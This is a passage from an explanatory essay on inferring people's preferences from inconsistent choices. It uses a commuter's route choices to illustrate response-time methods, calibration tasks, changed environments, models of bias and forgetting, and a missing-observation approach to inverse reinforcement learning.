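Here tanh(av) is the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one. The first line is the softmax rule with a value gap of 2av at temperature 1, so we can infer only the product of a and v from choices. Suppose a hasty driver has v = 0.5 and a = 1, and a careful driver has v = 0.25 and a = 2. Both take the better road 73% of the time, but the careful driver's decisions take four times as long on average (3.70 against 0.92). The softmax rule gives both drivers the same value gap, even though the careful driver's evidence for the better road is half as strong.

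*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relationship to learn preferences. Dividing the difference between the two choice frequencies by the average decision time gives v / a, which is 0.5 for the hasty driver and about 0.12 for the careful one. A linear regression then relates these ratios to the features of the options.

The method helps most when preferences are strong and adds little when they are weak. Over 100 mornings, a driver with a value gap of 5 and a driver with a gap of 20 would both take the motorway almost every time, but the second would decide about four times as fast. In simulations based on participants in three experiments, the method identified the best option more reliably than choices alone did. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so this result shows how useful response times would be if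 that model were right.

Real response times also contain information about preferences. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, offered 61 people the same first bet, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who decided faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 choices (a correlation of 0.43).

Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences without using the choices. They took the slowest 10% of each person's decisions, calculated the preference that would make the two options in each equally good, and averaged the results. In data on risk, delayed payments and sharing money, these estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from choices. By the same method, if a driver hesitates longest over toll roads that save about ten minutes, the driver probably dislikes the toll about as much as ten minutes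 of driving.

A slow choice is better evidence of near-indifference than a fast one. In these data, fast choices occurred at every strength of preference, while very slow ones occurred almost only near indifference. When people saw the same gambles again, the choices they reversed had originally taken 2.36 seconds, and the ones they repeated had taken 1.4 seconds. *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation* likewise reports that choices of the less valuable option were on average 108 milliseconds slower. Many inconsistent choices therefore seem to be between options that people value almost equally. Lapses can be fast, because someone who isn't comparing the options has no reason to hesitate, but they can also be slow, as when a driver is daydreaming.

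### Preferences without a noise formula

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal a preference without such an assumption, which choice frequencies alone cannot do. Suppose the motorway is better by 1 on 60% of mornings and the river road is better by 3 on the other 40%. The driver takes the motorway more often, but the river road is better by 0.6 on average. The softmax rule assumes symmetric noise, so it would rank the roads the wrong way round.

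If larger differences in value lead to faster choices, this driver will choose the river road faster than the motorway. The 2018 version of the paper gives an exact test. The motorway is better on average if

p × F_M(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_R(t) for every time t

where p is the share of trips on the motorway, and F_M(t) and F_R(t) are the shares of motorway and river-road choices that the driver makes within time t. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the driver must have chosen the motorway within it at least as often as the river road. The driver in the example fails this test at short time limits, so we cannot conclude that the motorway is better.

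The test can also identify indifference. If the driver takes each road half the time and the response times for both roads have the same distribution, the roads are equally good on average. If the driver takes each road equally often but always decides faster when choosing the river road, the river road is better.

All this works only if response times fall as the difference in value grows and nothing else systematically affects them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that people choose quickly when one option is obviously better in every respect, even if the difference in value is small. Impulses can speed up a choice too, and reading about the options takes time. Konovalov and Krajbich add that complexity, stakes and practice affect response times. A habit can also produce fast responses, as in Hardwick's experiment, and so be mistaken for a strong preference.

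Ordinary route records don't contain suitable response times, because the time a car spends at a junction depends mostly on traffic, and the driver may have chosen the route at home. A navigation app could time how long drivers take to choose between suggested routes, but it would have to allow for the time they spend reading the screen.

### Calibration on a known reward

Another approach is to measure someone's errors in a task where the researcher knows the reward. For example, the driver could play a route-planning game that pays for every minute saved. If the driver wants only the money, choosing the slower route is an error. The researcher can estimate the driver's lapse rate, planning depth and temperature in the game, then hold them fixed while inferring the reward from real trips.

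The correction is accurate only if the error rate in the game carries over to real choices. Suppose the driver lapses on 20% of choices in the game and takes the better of two real roads on 86.2% of mornings. Correcting for a 20% lapse rate raises the inferred value gap from 1.83 to 3. But if the driver concentrates better on the road and lapses on only 10% of mornings, the correct gap is 2.22, which is closer to the uncorrected estimate than to the corrected one.

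Another problem with temperature is that it has units. We can't convert a temperature of 50 pence in the game into minutes on the road until we know how much money a minute is worth to the driver, which may be what we wanted to find out. Lapse rates and planning depths don't have this problem.

There is little reason to expect precise estimates from one task to carry over to another. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* cites several studies in which a person's estimated attitude to risk in one task poorly predicted their attitude in another, or even in the same task later. These studies measured preferences rather than errors, but errors vary too. In the Horizon Task, the temperature roughly doubled between short and long games, and in the experiments by Nebe and colleagues, people who seemed habitual in one task did not reliably seem so in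 others. A calibration task should therefore resemble the real one as closely as possible, with similar time pressure, familiarity and stakes. Using the calibration task to find out which kinds of error people make is safer than borrowing its exact numbers.

### Changing the environment

A researcher can also fit a reward in one setting and test its predictions in another. Suppose the motorway saves 10 minutes and the driver takes it 90% of the time. Without lapses, this implies a value gap of about 2.2 at temperature 1, or 0.22 per minute. With 20% lapses, the gap could be 6, or 0.6 per minute. The two explanations predict different choices when roadworks or a new lane change the time saved.

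| Time the motorway saves | Motorway trips, mild preference without lapses | Motorway trips, strong preference with 20% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 75% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 99% | 90% |

The test assumes that the driver knows the new travel times and that nothing else about the driver has changed. It works only if the two explanations imply different responses to the change. Raising the toll, for example, can't distinguish a fixed default from a real preference. Accurate predictions in the new setting don't guarantee that the reward is correct, because errors can cancel out, as they did in McFadden's forecast for BART.

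Changing the reward for one action can show what causes apparent lapses. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) studied rats that kept making errors at a constant rate however clear the evidence was. When the researchers changed the size or probability of the reward for one action, only the lapses associated with that action changed. Inattention should not be so selective, so they concluded that the rats were exploring. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* offers another explanation, that earlier trials bias how an animal weighs the evidence on the current one. A constant error rate is therefore not enough to show inattention, though we can't infer from the evidence in rats how often people's apparent lapses have these other causes.

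Preferences estimated from some choices often predict new choices poorly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani compared standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution of noise, with a method based on response times. They used two datasets of repeated choices between gambles. The standard methods correctly predicted at most 60% of new choices in one dataset and 59% in the other, while the response-time method correctly predicted 76% and 72%.

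The response-time method compares every option with the same reference option. Suppose a driver usually chooses the motorway over both the river road and a hill road, but has never chosen between those two. For each comparison, we find the time by which the driver had chosen the motorway on half of all occasions. If that time is four seconds against the river road and two seconds against the hill road, the motorway's advantage over the river road is smaller, so the driver prefers the river road to the hill road. This reasoning assumes that the noise is symmetric, but it doesn't require a formula for the noise.

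Predicting exact choice frequencies requires the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair of options, as it does under the softmax rule. The response-time method lost its advantage under that assumption. This fits the evidence that people make more errors on some pairs than on others with the same difference in value, although predicting frequencies is also a different task from predicting which option someone will prefer.

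### Richer models of the person

Some of the missing structure can go into the model of behaviour. In 2022, Beliaev and colleagues proposed letting expertise vary between people and between states. Suppose one driver takes the faster road 95% of the time and another takes it 62% of the time. A model that gives both drivers the same reward can explain the difference by giving the second a temperature six times as high. Its estimate of which roads are good then depends mostly on the first driver's choices. But the second driver might instead care only a sixth as much about time. The choices fit both explanations, so the model separates skill from preference only by assuming that everyone wants the same thing.

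Laidlaw and Dragan proposed in 2022 a probability distribution over whole policies, which allows for people who deviate from the best policy in consistent ways. Under the softmax rule, a driver facing two equally good roads takes each with probability ½ every morning, even after ten mornings in a row on the river road. Suppose instead that each driver has a fixed probability of taking the river road, and that all probabilities are equally likely before any trips are observed. After ten trips on the river road, the predicted chance of an eleventh is 11/12, or 92%. The model can therefore predict a routine without inferring that the river road is better. It still requires an assumption about how common such routines are, because a strong preference would produce the same ten trips.

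An observer could learn the biases from data instead of specifying them in advance, as Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this also needs outside information, such as a set of tasks with known rewards. The observer can learn how people plan in those tasks and apply it to tasks with unknown rewards, provided people plan the same way in both.

Forgetting can produce actions that look random. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. At every step, each stored memory of the object had a fixed chance of disappearing. With perfect memory, the simulated person looked once and went straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they looked extra times before leaving. With a 70% chance, they sometimes turned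 back to check again, and with no memory they guessed without looking. A model that assumed perfect memory would have to attribute the return trips to randomness or a liking for the room.

Zhu and colleagues then inferred the chance of forgetting from the simulated person's movements. Their method keeps many possible values for this chance, simulates what the person would remember under each, and gives more weight to values that predict the next action well. After 100 steps, the average error was less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first because they often led to the same actions.

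The explanation also affected what help was useful. A simulated assistant learned to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, but to tell the most forgetful ones directly where to go. However, the method was given the reward, the maze layout and the form of the forgetting, and had to infer only the rate of forgetting. The main experiments included no real people and no comparison with an ordinary softmax model, so they do not show how much the memory component would improve predictions of human behaviour.

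### How much the record would have to be missing

Other inconsistent choices may be sensible responses to something the record leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If 25% of patients have low blood pressure but the data omit it, the softmax rule makes treatment B better by 1.10 for every patient and treats every use of A as an error, even though the doctors may have made none.

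Benac and colleagues ask how little information we would have to add for the actions to look optimal. They first fit an ordinary maximum causal entropy reward to the recorded data and keep it fixed. They then adjust the reward separately for each trajectory in particular regions of the state space, penalizing the total size of the adjustments. The adjustments stand in for the missing observations, but we cannot tell from them what those observations were.

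In simulated navigation tasks, hidden facts determined whether the demonstrator turned left or right at certain places. In the simplest task, the ordinary model matched 67.9% of the actions around the turn, and the adjusted model matched 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turn, 1.1 when one fact governed two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts governed two turns. The adjustments therefore reflected how much information was missing rather than how many choices it affected.

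Another test of the method used records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care. With every recorded measurement as input, the ordinary model matched 63.2% of treatment decisions, and the adjusted model matched 89.4% with an average adjustment of 5.6. With only the time since the start of the record as input, the adjustment rose to 13.7. Adding measurements with little predictive value hardly changed the adjustment.

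These accuracies measure fit, not prediction, because each patient's adjustments come from the same treatment decisions that the model has to match. The method also assumes that the doctors chose almost optimally, so it would count any random mistakes as missing information. The result is best read as an estimate of how much the record would have to omit if the doctors made almost no errors. A large adjustment is a reason to look for unrecorded facts before concluding that the doctors were careless or indifferent between treatments.

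### The cost of more freedom

A more flexible model can account for more kinds of behaviour, but the data may not distinguish between them. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* compared versions of a softmax model with and without a lapse rate. The temperature could already vary between conditions, and adding a lapse rate made the estimated predictive accuracy slightly worse, by less than the standard error of the difference. This doesn't rule out lapses, because the lapse rate and the temperature both represent inconsistent choices, so a flexible temperature may leave little for the lapse rate to explain.

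Giving the model more free parameters can also make the inferred reward less certain. Suppose a driver takes a toll road 27% of the time when it saves 5 minutes and 73% of the time when it saves 15. The log-odds are −1 and +1, so under a model with a single temperature and no default, the toll must be exactly as bad as 10 minutes of driving.

If each junction can have its own temperature, any toll between 5 and 15 minutes fits the same choices perfectly. If the driver can also have an unknown default against toll roads, the range widens further. With a default of about 7 to 1 against them, the choices would fit even a driver who does not mind paying tolls.
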